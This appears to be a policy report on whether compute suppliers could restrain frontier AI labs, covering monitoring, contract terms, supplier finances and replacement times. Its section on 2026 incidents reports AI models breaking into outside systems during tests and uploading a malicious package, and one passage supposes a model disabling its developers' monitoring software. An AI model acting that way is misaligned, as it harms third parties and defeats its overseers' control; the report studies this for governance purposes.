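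A provider can probably also tell training from inference. In 2024, a frontier training run kept tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside internet. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs could classify AI work across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to real data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator. Reinforcement learning could also make training harder to distinguish, because the model produces huge numbers of answers during training, which looks a lot like inference.

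Amazon already knows, without a classifier, that Anthropic trains frontier models. To decide when to cut the lab off, it would need to know whether the next model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether the lab has skipped its safety tests. Two training runs can use the same chips for the same number of days and differ only in their data. In 2024 a provider could not check what data a lab was using, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without looking at the lab's code and data.

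Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what each big job is for and check the answers against the records. This could expose a lab that claimed to be serving users while it trained a new model. It would not help if a lab honestly declared a training run but misjudged how dangerous the model would be. A lab that uses several clouds is harder to follow, because each provider sees only the work on its own machines.

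### Encryption, promises and privacy law

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have deliberately limited what they can see of their customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how all three encrypt stored data. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the keys, so that the cloud company cannot read the files. Computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it, which could expose it to the provider. To prevent this, all three companies sell confidential computing, which processes the data inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot look into.

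Contracts also limit what a supplier can check. Under its standard agreement, AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. Checking whether the customer has broken the acceptable use policy isn't one of the exceptions, although that policy allows AWS to investigate suspected violations. A lawyer might argue that policing a service is part of providing it. If that argument failed, AWS would have to work from its business records, as Microsoft's lawyers did with Unit 8200. Google's terms are less restrictive, since they allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

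Cloud companies monitor customers more closely when they provide the AI model themselves. Google Cloud may log customers' prompts to its frontier models, and the models' responses, to detect abuse. Google may therefore be able to learn more about a small business that uses Gemini than about a lab that trains a rival to Gemini on Google's chips.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, so it would not stop Amazon from examining a customer's files for its own reasons. But if a company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent and apply the same limits. In *United States v. Bebris*, a federal appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reason to scan for images of child sexual abuse. Lu thinks a cloud provider could make a similar argument if a customer developed a model in breach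 of its terms. A written rule against dangerous training would therefore give the provider its own reason to investigate.

She also expects courts to distinguish between kinds of information. The Fourth Amendment probably does not protect the number of chips a lab rents or the hours it uses them, because the lab shares those facts with its provider in the ordinary course of business. Encrypted training data is probably private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, and has argued that encryption alone cannot create a right to privacy. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. A law that made monitoring compulsory would also raise a First Amendment problem, because forcing a provider to write decryption software is probably compelled speech.

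Confidential computing could eventually help suppliers as well as hinder them. A lab might use it to prove that it had trained on permitted data, or had run an agreed safety test, without showing anyone its files. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that this needed more technical work. If it became practical, a supplier could require such proof in its contract and would not have to catch the lab doing something wrong.

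### Where the wording stops

Evidence is useful only if it points to something the contract forbids. The gap in AWS's acceptable use policy over dangerous training also exists in Microsoft's and Google's:

| Conduct | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into another company's system | Banned | Banned | Banned only if illegal or a violation of someone's legal rights |
| Spreading malicious software | Covered by the ban on breaching security | Banned | Banned |
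| Training a model that could cause a catastrophe | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Releasing a model with weak safeguards | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Losing control of a model inside the lab's own systems | No rule unless it breaches security | No rule unless it disrupts a service or network | No rule unless it interferes with Google's services |

Some clauses are narrower than they sound. AWS's clause on "other serious harm" covers only customers who "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage" that harm. A lab that carelessly builds a model capable of helping someone poison a water supply has done none of those things. Google Cloud forbids illegal activity, including violence that can cause death, but training a risky model is usually legal.

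The bans on illegal use would cover more if the law prohibited more. Lu notes that the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on models that pose "systemic risk". A lab that ignored them might be using Microsoft's cloud "in a way prohibited by law", which the company's *For Online Services* forbids. But Microsoft would have to judge whether the lab had met a complicated legal standard, and it would probably prefer to wait for a regulator to decide.

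All three companies have separate rules for AI, but these mostly concern people who use the companies' AI products. AWS (2025) forbids customers to use its AI services to kill with a weapon that no human authorises or controls. It also requires human oversight when customers use AI for decisions that affect someone's health or rights. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the use of generative AI in Google's products, and Microsoft's AI code of conduct covers Microsoft's AI services. A clinic that uses Claude through AWS to help diagnose patients must therefore assess the risks and arrange human oversight. When Anthropic rents plain AWS machines to train Claude, AWS's AI rules do not seem to apply, though they might if Anthropic used AWS's machine-learning software for the training.

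Suppliers could fill these gaps quickly for ordinary customers. AWS last updated its acceptable use policy in July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but it can change the policy at any time by posting a new version. Google Cloud (2026) has already replaced the version of its policy dated 9 February. Microsoft has less freedom, because the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed until the subscription ends. A supplier might have to bargain for a new clause in a frontier lab's negotiated contract.

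### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

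Other labs had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems. According to Information Age (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Of these labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on outside suppliers that could have cut them off.

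If Anthropic's tests ran on AWS under the standard terms, the tests probably broke those terms. The ban on violating the security of "any" network or computer does not mention intent. Anthropic also could not easily blame the model, because the customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it.

Microsoft's version is more open to argument. It forbids customers to "try to gain unauthorized access", and Anthropic could say it was trying to run a simulation. The rule also applies to anyone who uses the service through the customer, but nobody knows whether a court would count an AI model as such a user. Microsoft's separate ban on distributing malware would be easier to apply to the malicious package.

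Google would find this hardest, because its rule on unauthorised access protects only Google's own services and equipment. It would have to show that the lab had broken the law, violated the victims' legal rights or distributed something destructive. The main US law against hacking generally applies only when someone enters a system intentionally, so an accidental break-in might not be a crime.

AWS could have suspended the lab immediately, but ending the contract for cause would have been harder than it was with Parler. Under the current agreement, AWS can terminate immediately over such a problem only if the customer cannot fix it, or has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. The lab could have fixed the problem well within that time by disconnecting its test environment from the internet.

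It is unclear whether any supplier responded to the break-ins. Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had long-term agreements with Anthropic when it filed to go public in late October, so none of them had dropped it. But a private warning or a short suspension of one account could easily have gone unnoticed.

There were also good reasons not to cut Anthropic off. The company published the incidents itself, and punishing it severely would have encouraged other labs to hide theirs. A supplier depends on such disclosures because a few unauthorised connections would be hard to spot among the normal traffic of a lab's AI agents. The victims could complain to the cloud company only if they knew about the break-in and could trace it. A more proportionate response would have been to stop the lab's cybersecurity tests until it showed that it had isolated them from the internet.

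The standard terms cover these incidents mostly because they resemble ordinary hacking. A model might instead turn off the software its developers use to monitor it, without touching anyone else's computers. That could be a more serious sign that the lab was losing control, but it would probably not breach any of the three policies.

### What the suppliers have at stake

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have large sums invested in the labs they supply. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors collected many of the figures in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in July 2026. Amazon had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2025 and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mostly because its Anthropic shares had risen. In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft said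 it would invest up to $5 billion. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025.

Suppliers sell even more to the labs. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and almost half went to Microsoft. Those payments equal about 6% of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year, a far larger share than came from its work for Unit 8200. Amazon's deal to supply Anthropic with its Trainium chips is reportedly worth nearly $100 billion, and Google's deal with Anthropic covers up to a million chips. Forlini reported that Anthropic plans to spend as much as $567 billion on compute.

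A supplier that cuts off a lab loses the lab's business, and if it also owns shares in the lab, those shares fall in value. Anthropic was reportedly worth about $965 billion after its fundraising in May 2026. If a cut-off reduced that value by a tenth, an investor with a tenth of the company would lose nearly $10 billion on paper. Other companies have guaranteed debt that depends on the lab's payments. An investment vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. Broadcom might have to pay if Anthropic could not pay its rent on the chips.

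Competition, however, could give suppliers a reason to cut off a lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might gain customers if Anthropic faltered, so they could be tempted to call it dangerous when it was only successful. The same rivalry could deter a supplier with a genuine safety concern, because the lab could accuse it of trying to hurt a competitor. Parler had almost no evidence that Amazon wanted to help one of Parler's competitors, but Anthropic's lawyers could easily point out that Google competes with Anthropic.

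Contracts also affect how much a supplier risks by suspending a lab or by continuing to serve it. AWS's standard agreement excludes claims for lost profits and limits most damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a mistaken suspension might cost AWS far less than it cost the customer. A frontier lab would probably negotiate better protection. The agreement also requires the customer to defend AWS against outsiders' claims over the customer's use of the service. AWS therefore has less reason to worry about what a lab does, unless the damage exceeds what the lab can pay.

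The standard terms make it particularly easy to cut off a lab at a government's request. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and a request need not be a court order. A cloud company that wanted to avoid trouble with an official like Hegseth could use that clause without first finding that the lab's work was dangerous.

### Do owners have more reason to be careful?

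But suppliers that own part of a lab are arguably the most likely to restrain it. If an AI model caused a disaster, they could lose their whole investment, and new laws might restrict their own AI businesses. They also have quieter ways to influence the lab than turning off its machines.

Whether the first half of this reply holds depends on how much a cut-off would damage the lab. Let S be the value of the supplier's stake and f the fraction of it that a cut-off would destroy. Let Δp be the amount by which the cut-off would reduce the probability of a disaster that made the stake worthless. Owning the stake then changes the supplier's expected gain from a cut-off by roughly:

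Δp × S − f × S = (Δp − f) × S

So ownership makes the supplier more willing to cut off the lab only if Δp is larger than f. Suppose a supplier has a stake worth $100 billion, and a cut-off would reduce the lab's value by 20% and the chance of disaster by two percentage points. The supplier would give up $20 billion to protect $2 billion of expected value. In this case, a larger stake would make it less willing to cut off the lab.

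The calculation favours measures that cost the lab little. If Amazon could persuade Anthropic to run another month of tests, f might be close to zero, and a large stake would be a good reason to insist. Ownership therefore seems to encourage quiet pressure rather than cut-offs, except when the danger is large and obvious.

Amazon has some means of applying that pressure, such as declining to invest the additional $5 billion. It has also arranged a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute. A supplier can also ask about safety before it signs a new lease, as Musk says he did. But Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so it can't outvote the lab's managers. And Anthropic is worth nearly a trillion dollars, so it can probably raise $5 billion from someone else.

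Private influence leaves little evidence, so it is hard to know how often suppliers use it or whether labs listen. Even a supplier that owned an entire lab would have too little reason to be careful, because it could lose only its own money. Most of the people who died in an AI-assisted pandemic would have no financial stake in the lab, and its owner would consider their deaths only because of lawsuits, regulation or conscience.

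## How fast could a lab replace a lost supplier?

A lab cut off by a supplier would be short of compute until it found as much elsewhere. It could copy a model to another company's machines in less than an hour and sign a contract for new capacity within weeks, but then it would have to wait for the machines. Anthropic told investors that it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic has also found very large amounts at short notice, but at a higher price.

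### How Anthropic divides its business

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the company's amended filing to go public. The largest were:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|
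| Broadcom (leased chips) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same as Google |
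| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Same as Google, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The minimum payments to the three clouds come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The Broadcom terms come from an earlier draft of the filing, which Reuters described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by KSL. Anthropic also has smaller suppliers, including AMD, Lambda and Nscale. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which its prospectus does not name.

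Most of these terms restrict Anthropic's freedom to leave. It is less clear when Google, Amazon or Microsoft could end their contracts. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if its compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". It also said that the big clouds might "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. A supplier could therefore reduce the lab's compute or raise its price without cutting it off.

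Outsiders can't see how much processing power each supplier provides. Anthropic published several of its supplier agreements with the filing but blacked out details such as the price of each group of chips and the capacity targets in Amazon's agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Spending is a rough guide to each supplier's share, and it suggests that SpaceX matters much more than its place in the table implies.

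Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including about $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer that quarter. Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

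Later agreements raise Anthropic's payments to SpaceX from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. If Anthropic's only other new compute spending were its Microsoft contract, about 60% of its compute spending would go to SpaceX. SpaceX would supply a smaller share of the processing power, because short-term compute costs Anthropic "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. If SpaceX charged twice as much per unit as the other suppliers, its share would be about 40%. SpaceX can leave more easily than the other suppliers, and it may also be the hardest for Anthropic to replace.

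### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published no such filing, so outsiders know less about its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed agreements at $730.4 billion. Oracle has about $300 billion, or 41%, and Microsoft has $250 billion, or 34%. Amazon has $248 billion across both labs. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI, or 19% of OpenAI's total. Other suppliers, including CoreWeave, share the remaining $42 billion or so.

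These shares are approximate because they come from an investors' newsletter, AIStockWire, whose totals mix minimum payments with upper limits. They also describe what OpenAI plans to buy over many years, not the machines it uses today. Much of Oracle's capacity has yet to be built, so if Oracle withdrew now, OpenAI would mostly lose future capacity. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed the cancellation terms for most of their contracts.

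OpenAI has reasons unrelated to safety to prepare for losing a supplier. Oracle has to pay for the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for the contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle evidently expected people to doubt its funding, since it denied such reports before they appeared.

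The same month, OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses AMD's chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about a quarter of the power OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also been reducing its dependence on Nvidia. In October 2025, it announced plans to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips and ten gigawatts of chips that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom.

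Google is much safer because it has its own chips and data centres. No landlord or cloud company could take away most of its compute on 90 days' notice. It still needs TSMC to make its chips and other companies to supply the memory, and it has bought some capacity from SpaceX. But for the most part, these suppliers could only slow its growth.

Anthropic is moving partway towards Google's position. Its first dedicated data centre under the Anthropic Direct programme opened in 2026, but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its main protection is in its contracts. A cloud company can often suspend a customer for breaking its acceptable use policy, whereas Broadcom can end its chip leases only if Anthropic defaults.

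### Which layers are hardest to replace?

A lab could lose a supplier at any stage of the chain. How soon it would notice and how long it would take to find a replacement vary widely. The times below are rough estimates based on contract dates and production times.

| What the lab loses | Alternatives | When it would notice | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud machines | Several large companies and many small ones | At once, or when the notice ends | Months at a high price, otherwise 12 to 18 months |
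| A data-centre site with power | Many landlords, but few with power ready | At once, or when the notice ends | One to three years |
| New chips from one designer | Three other big designers | When the next delivery fails to arrive | Months if the lab already uses other chips, longer if not |
| Chip manufacture by TSMC | Samsung and Intel, on a much smaller scale | After about four months | Years |
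| ASML's lithography machines | None for the most advanced chips | Probably after years | Unknown |

A cutoff by the suppliers that are hardest to replace would take the longest to hurt the lab. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has and would mainly lose the ability to expand. If TSMC stopped making a chip, its designer would have to rework the design for another manufacturer's process, which usually takes more than a year.

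Sites are hard to replace because electricity is hard to secure. Anthropic's contracts for some dedicated power and data centres initially run for 20 years, and some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations. Global Data Center Hub considers power the main limit on Anthropic's plans. However, a finished site could take whichever chips were available, because Anthropic secures the buildings first and chooses most of the chips later.

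Anthropic's supply looks more diversified across cloud companies than across chip designers. Google designs the TPUs in its own cloud and, apparently, the ones that Broadcom leases to Anthropic. Zinner reported that Anthropic also plans to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity from several providers for 2028 to 2031. If Google stopped supplying new TPUs to anyone who served Anthropic, the lab could lose far more than its contract with Google Cloud. Another $206 billion or so of Anthropic's agreements involve Nvidia's chips, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Cloud companies supply those chips to Anthropic, so Nvidia would need their cooperation to keep new chips from Anthropic.

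### Moving a lab's work

Data is the easiest thing to move. Unit 8200 reportedly moved about 1,000 terabytes a day out of Microsoft's cloud. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would take about three minutes to copy at that rate. To resume an unfinished training run, a lab would also need the numbers that the training software keeps for each weight. These might make the copy eight times larger, but copying it would still take less than half an hour. Training data could be much larger. Copying 50,000 terabytes would take 50 days, although a lab could start with the parts it needed most and might already have copies elsewhere.

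Moving the software takes longer if the new machines have different chips. Models run on small programs called kernels, which tell a chip how to do each calculation and when to fetch numbers from memory. Engineers tune each kernel for one kind of chip. They write kernels for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, while Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA and Amazon's Trainium chips use a toolkit called Neuron. The chips also differ in how much memory they have and how they are networked, so the lab has to divide the model among them differently.

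The lab then has to check that the model behaves the same on the new chips. Small differences in rounding can build up during a long training run and ruin it. Serving a finished model can go wrong too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a compiler fault on Google's chips had sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word, even though Anthropic had been using those chips for years.

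Anthropic has already done most of this work for chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and tells investors that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool". That claim appeals to investors, and is probably truer of serving users than of training. Patrick Moorhead, a chip industry analyst, said that switching between chips is still difficult, especially for training, and that only the largest AI companies can afford it. Business Insider published his comments, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 then reported in *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026). Another analyst, Gil Luria, thought OpenAI probably used several kinds of chip too. Nobody has published how many engineers or months a frontier lab needs to move a large training run from one kind of chip to another.

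A lab could avoid most of the rewriting by finding more of the chips it already used, but only if someone had them to spare. Anthropic said that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that frontier compute was so scarce that it could easily find other customers for the machines Anthropic was using, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The same shortage would make it hard for a lab to find replacements. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 89% of the value of all signed AI compute contracts, so each would find that much of the capacity it might want is already promised to the other.

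Money would be less of a problem for Anthropic. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to its *S-1/A-3* (2026), the version of its filing dated 17 November, it planned to raise at least $56 billion more by selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. It could outbid most other customers for any capacity that became available. But getting compute quickly is expensive, and Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to the extra cost of short-term compute and to a donation programme.

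A lab can sign new contracts quickly, but that does not guarantee that the machines will arrive. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows the speed of signing. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be ended or depend on conditions, such as the supplier getting a loan, a building or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. About $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda will lapse if Lambda does not get a lease on its facility. Even Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

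### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a supplier providing 20% of a lab's compute gives 90 days' notice, and the lab replaces that compute at a steady rate over nine months, starting on the day of the notice. After three months the lab has replaced a third of it, so when the supplier switches off its machines, the lab is short 13.3% of its compute. The gap then shrinks and closes six months later.

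Let s be the supplier's share of the lab's compute, n the notice period in months, and r the number of months the lab needs to replace everything. If r is longer than n, the gap at the cut-off is:

g = s × (1 − n/r)

The average gap while the lab catches up is half of g, so the total loss, measured in months of the lab's full compute, is:

L = ½ × g × (r − n)

In the example, L is ½ × 13.3% × 6, or 0.4 months. That is 3.3% of a year's compute, or about 12 days. Changing one assumption at a time, and then all three together, gives:

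| Case | Gap at cut-off | Time until it closes | Loss, as a share of a year's compute | Loss in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% supplier, 90 days' notice, nine months to replace | 13.3% | 6 months | 3.3% | 12 |
| No notice | 20% | 9 months | 7.5% | 27 |
| 18 months to replace | 16.7% | 15 months | 10.4% | 38 |
| 60% supplier | 40% | 6 months | 10% | 37 |
| 60% supplier, no notice, 18 months to replace | 60% | 18 months | 45% | 164 |

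The 60% case is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the lab can find three times as much compute in the same nine months. At the rate in the first example, the lab would need 27 months. With 90 days' notice, it would then lose 53% of a year's compute, or 195 days' worth.

Assuming a steady rate is also optimistic, because capacity usually arrives in large blocks when a building opens. If all of it arrived in the ninth month, the loss in the first example would be 37 days instead of 12.

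Anthropic's deals with SpaceX suggest that nine months can be realistic. Anthropic announced the first lease in May 2026, and expected its monthly payments to SpaceX by December to almost equal its average monthly spending on all compute in the third quarter. But SpaceX already had a huge data centre that it could not fill. A lab that lost a supplier in 2027 would need to find another company with similar spare capacity.

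SpaceX could stop supplying Anthropic in April or May 2027 if it gave notice as soon as its contracts allowed. If SpaceX supplied 40% of Anthropic's compute and replacing it took 18 months, Anthropic would lose about 76 days' worth of compute. Anthropic might do better, because it already plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. But it would have to use that capacity to fill the gap rather than to grow, as it had hoped.

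For a growing lab, the loss would mostly slow its growth. If a lab tripled its compute every year, as OpenAI roughly has, and suddenly lost 13.3% of it, it would have about as much as it had seven weeks earlier. If it lost 60%, it would have about as much as it had ten months earlier.

### Losing a training run, a service or the next expansion

The calculation treats all compute as interchangeable, but a big training run needs a large block of it in one place. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, so a sudden shutdown would destroy only the work done since the last copy. To continue the run, the lab would need another cluster. If the run had 30 days left on 100,000 chips and the lab could find only 50,000 similar ones, the rest would take about 60 days. If the lab could find no cluster large enough, the run would stop even though the lab still had most of its compute.

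But with 90 days' notice, the lab might well finish the run before it lost the machines. A supplier that wanted to stop a particular model could not rely on a contract with that notice period.

Losing machines that serve users would do more immediate damage to the business. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. Some customers who moved to OpenAI or Google during an outage might stay there after Claude was working again.

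A lab would therefore probably take machines from research to keep its products running. Anthropic has plenty of research compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year. Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the bill.

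If compute divides the way spending does, Anthropic could cover the 13.3% gap by cutting research by 18%, and its customers might notice nothing. With a 40% gap, it would have to cut research by more than half. If it suddenly lost 60%, it could in principle still serve everyone, but it would have less than a fifth of its research compute left. In practice, many users would lose access for a while because the lab could not move them all to other machines at once. A supplier worried about the lab's next model might welcome the research cuts, but they would not help a supplier worried about a model already on sale, because the lab would be protecting that service.

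A refusal to expand would affect a lab much more slowly. If the lab buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, machines that a supplier refused to sell in December 2026 would have arrived between December 2027 and June 2028. The lab's current training runs and customers would be unaffected, and it would have at least a year to find another seller. If it found one in time, it might only have to pay a higher price. If every other supplier had already sold its capacity, the lab would have to train its next models with less compute than planned, and it could not make up the difference by moving machines between uses.

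## If others step in, does withdrawal reduce risk, and is it still owed?

When a lab loses compute, others can use the same chips, and some of the most likely new customers are other frontier labs. A cut-off can therefore set one lab back without reducing the danger to the public, and could even increase it.

### A simple model of displacement

Suppose lab A loses a units of compute, and other labs gain a fraction b of them. Each unit carries a risk of r_A while A has it and r_B when another lab has it. The change in total risk is:

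ΔR = a × (b × r_B − r_A)

Risk falls only if b is less than r_A/r_B. Nobody can measure risk per unit of compute, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If A loses 10 units and r_A is 1, the results are:

| Risk per unit at other labs (r_B) | Risk falls if b is below | Change in risk if b = 0.5 | Change in risk if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | −3.75 | +1.25 |
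| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +8 |

If other labs take 90% of the chips withdrawn from lab A and are as risky as A, the withdrawal removes only a tenth of the risk those chips carried. It increases the risk if the other labs are a quarter riskier than A.

A supplier therefore has to know whether a lab is more dangerous than whoever would get its chips instead. This is hard to judge because labs differ in how much they disclose. A supplier that dropped the lab with the most published break-ins might be dropping the most honest one.

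The supplier has more control over b. It could leave the chips idle and forgo the income, or rent them to companies that don't train frontier models. Renting them to such companies would probably not bring b to zero, because a bank that took the chips would no longer need the ones it had planned to rent elsewhere, and another lab could take those.

The fraction b can also be greater than 1. Suppose A loses 10 units, of which 9 go to other labs, and then outbids banks and drug companies for 6 units from another cloud provider. A's net loss, a, is 4 units and its rivals have gained 9, so b is 9/4, or 2.25. Frontier labs together now have 5 more units than before the cut-off, and in the model risk falls only if A was more than 2.25 times as risky as its rivals. This could happen, since Anthropic has plenty of cash and most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the frontier labs.

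### What the model leaves out

In the model, every unit of compute adds the same risk, but training a dangerous AI model may take some minimum amount. If the minimum is 100 units and lab A has 105, losing 10 stops A from training one. If lab B had 50 units and gets 9 of the 10 units A lost, it is still far short of the minimum. If B already had 95, the extra 9 take it past the minimum.

The model also assumes that the labs behave as they did before, but competitors respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews the research on such races. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that labs have less incentive to be careful when finishing first is worth a lot. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. If A is the leader, handing its chips to smaller rivals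 might therefore shift resources towards speed. But if A is one of several labs chasing a leader, a cut-off might take it out of the race and allow the leader to slow down.

Labs also need compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety knowledge as building up over time and reducing the danger. A lab short of compute might cut this research first to keep training, which would raise r_A.

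Finally, a supplier that leaves gives up its influence over what the lab does next. If SpaceX ended its lease in 2027 and Anthropic built a more dangerous model in 2028, SpaceX could no longer ask for extra tests or threaten to leave.

### Why withdrawal might help anyway

Large clusters rarely change hands in a day, because a new tenant has to sign a contract and get its software working. If the chips stand idle for m months of the first year and then all go to other labs, b for that year is 1 − m/12. With three idle months, b would be 0.75. If r_B is 1.25, first-year risk would then fall by 0.625, whereas an immediate handover would raise it by 2.5. But from the second year on, risk would be 2.5 higher than without the cut-off. The delay is useful if people act during it, for example if a regulator finishes a rule or researchers find a fault in the lab's tests. It would be most useful just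 before a lab started a training run that it was not ready to control.

A lab that loses its supplier may need many months to find as much compute elsewhere, and will pay more for it. The higher price may not make its AI systems safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race each other and divide their compute between safety and performance. If compute becomes more expensive for all of them, their systems become safer only if safety gets hard enough to achieve as performance rises, because the developers then cut performance by more than they cut safety. But a cut-off raises the price mainly for one lab, and its rivals may pay slightly less because they can bid for the chips it lost.

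A public cut-off might also lead regulators and customers to scrutinize a lab more closely. A cloud company that gives up billions of dollars a year to stop serving the lab is more believable than a critic who gives up nothing, especially if the company owns shares in the lab.

A cut-off might also make rival labs more cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing indefinitely when that risk is low, but they do not race when it is high. If a cut-off convinced lab B that the work was more dangerous than it had believed, B might slow down even with A's chips in its data centre.

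A supplier sends no such signal if it quietly uses a 90-day exit and gives no reason. The signal would be weaker from a competitor such as Google, because people would doubt its motives.

If one supplier withdraws, others might follow its example. Six potential hosts turned Parler away after Amazon had called it a danger. Similar refusals would make it harder for an AI lab to replace the computing power it had lost.

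Threatening to withdraw may work better than withdrawing, since no chips have to move. Let p be the probability that the lab gives in, and d the amount by which its change of conduct would reduce risk. If it refuses, the supplier carries out the threat and risk changes by ΔR. The expected change is:

(1 − p) × ΔR − p × d

In the case where withdrawal raises risk by 1.25, suppose the lab could reduce risk by 3 by running the tests the supplier wanted. Threatening to withdraw then reduces expected risk if the chance that the lab gives in is above about 29%, even though carrying out the threat would raise risk.

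However, the lab may not believe a threat to cut it off, because it knows that the supplier would lose money and make the world more dangerous by carrying it out. The supplier could make the threat more believable by writing it into the contract, for example with a clause that suspends access to a cluster until the lab has completed an agreed safety test. It could also commit to leaving the chips idle, at great expense, so that carrying out the threat would reduce risk.

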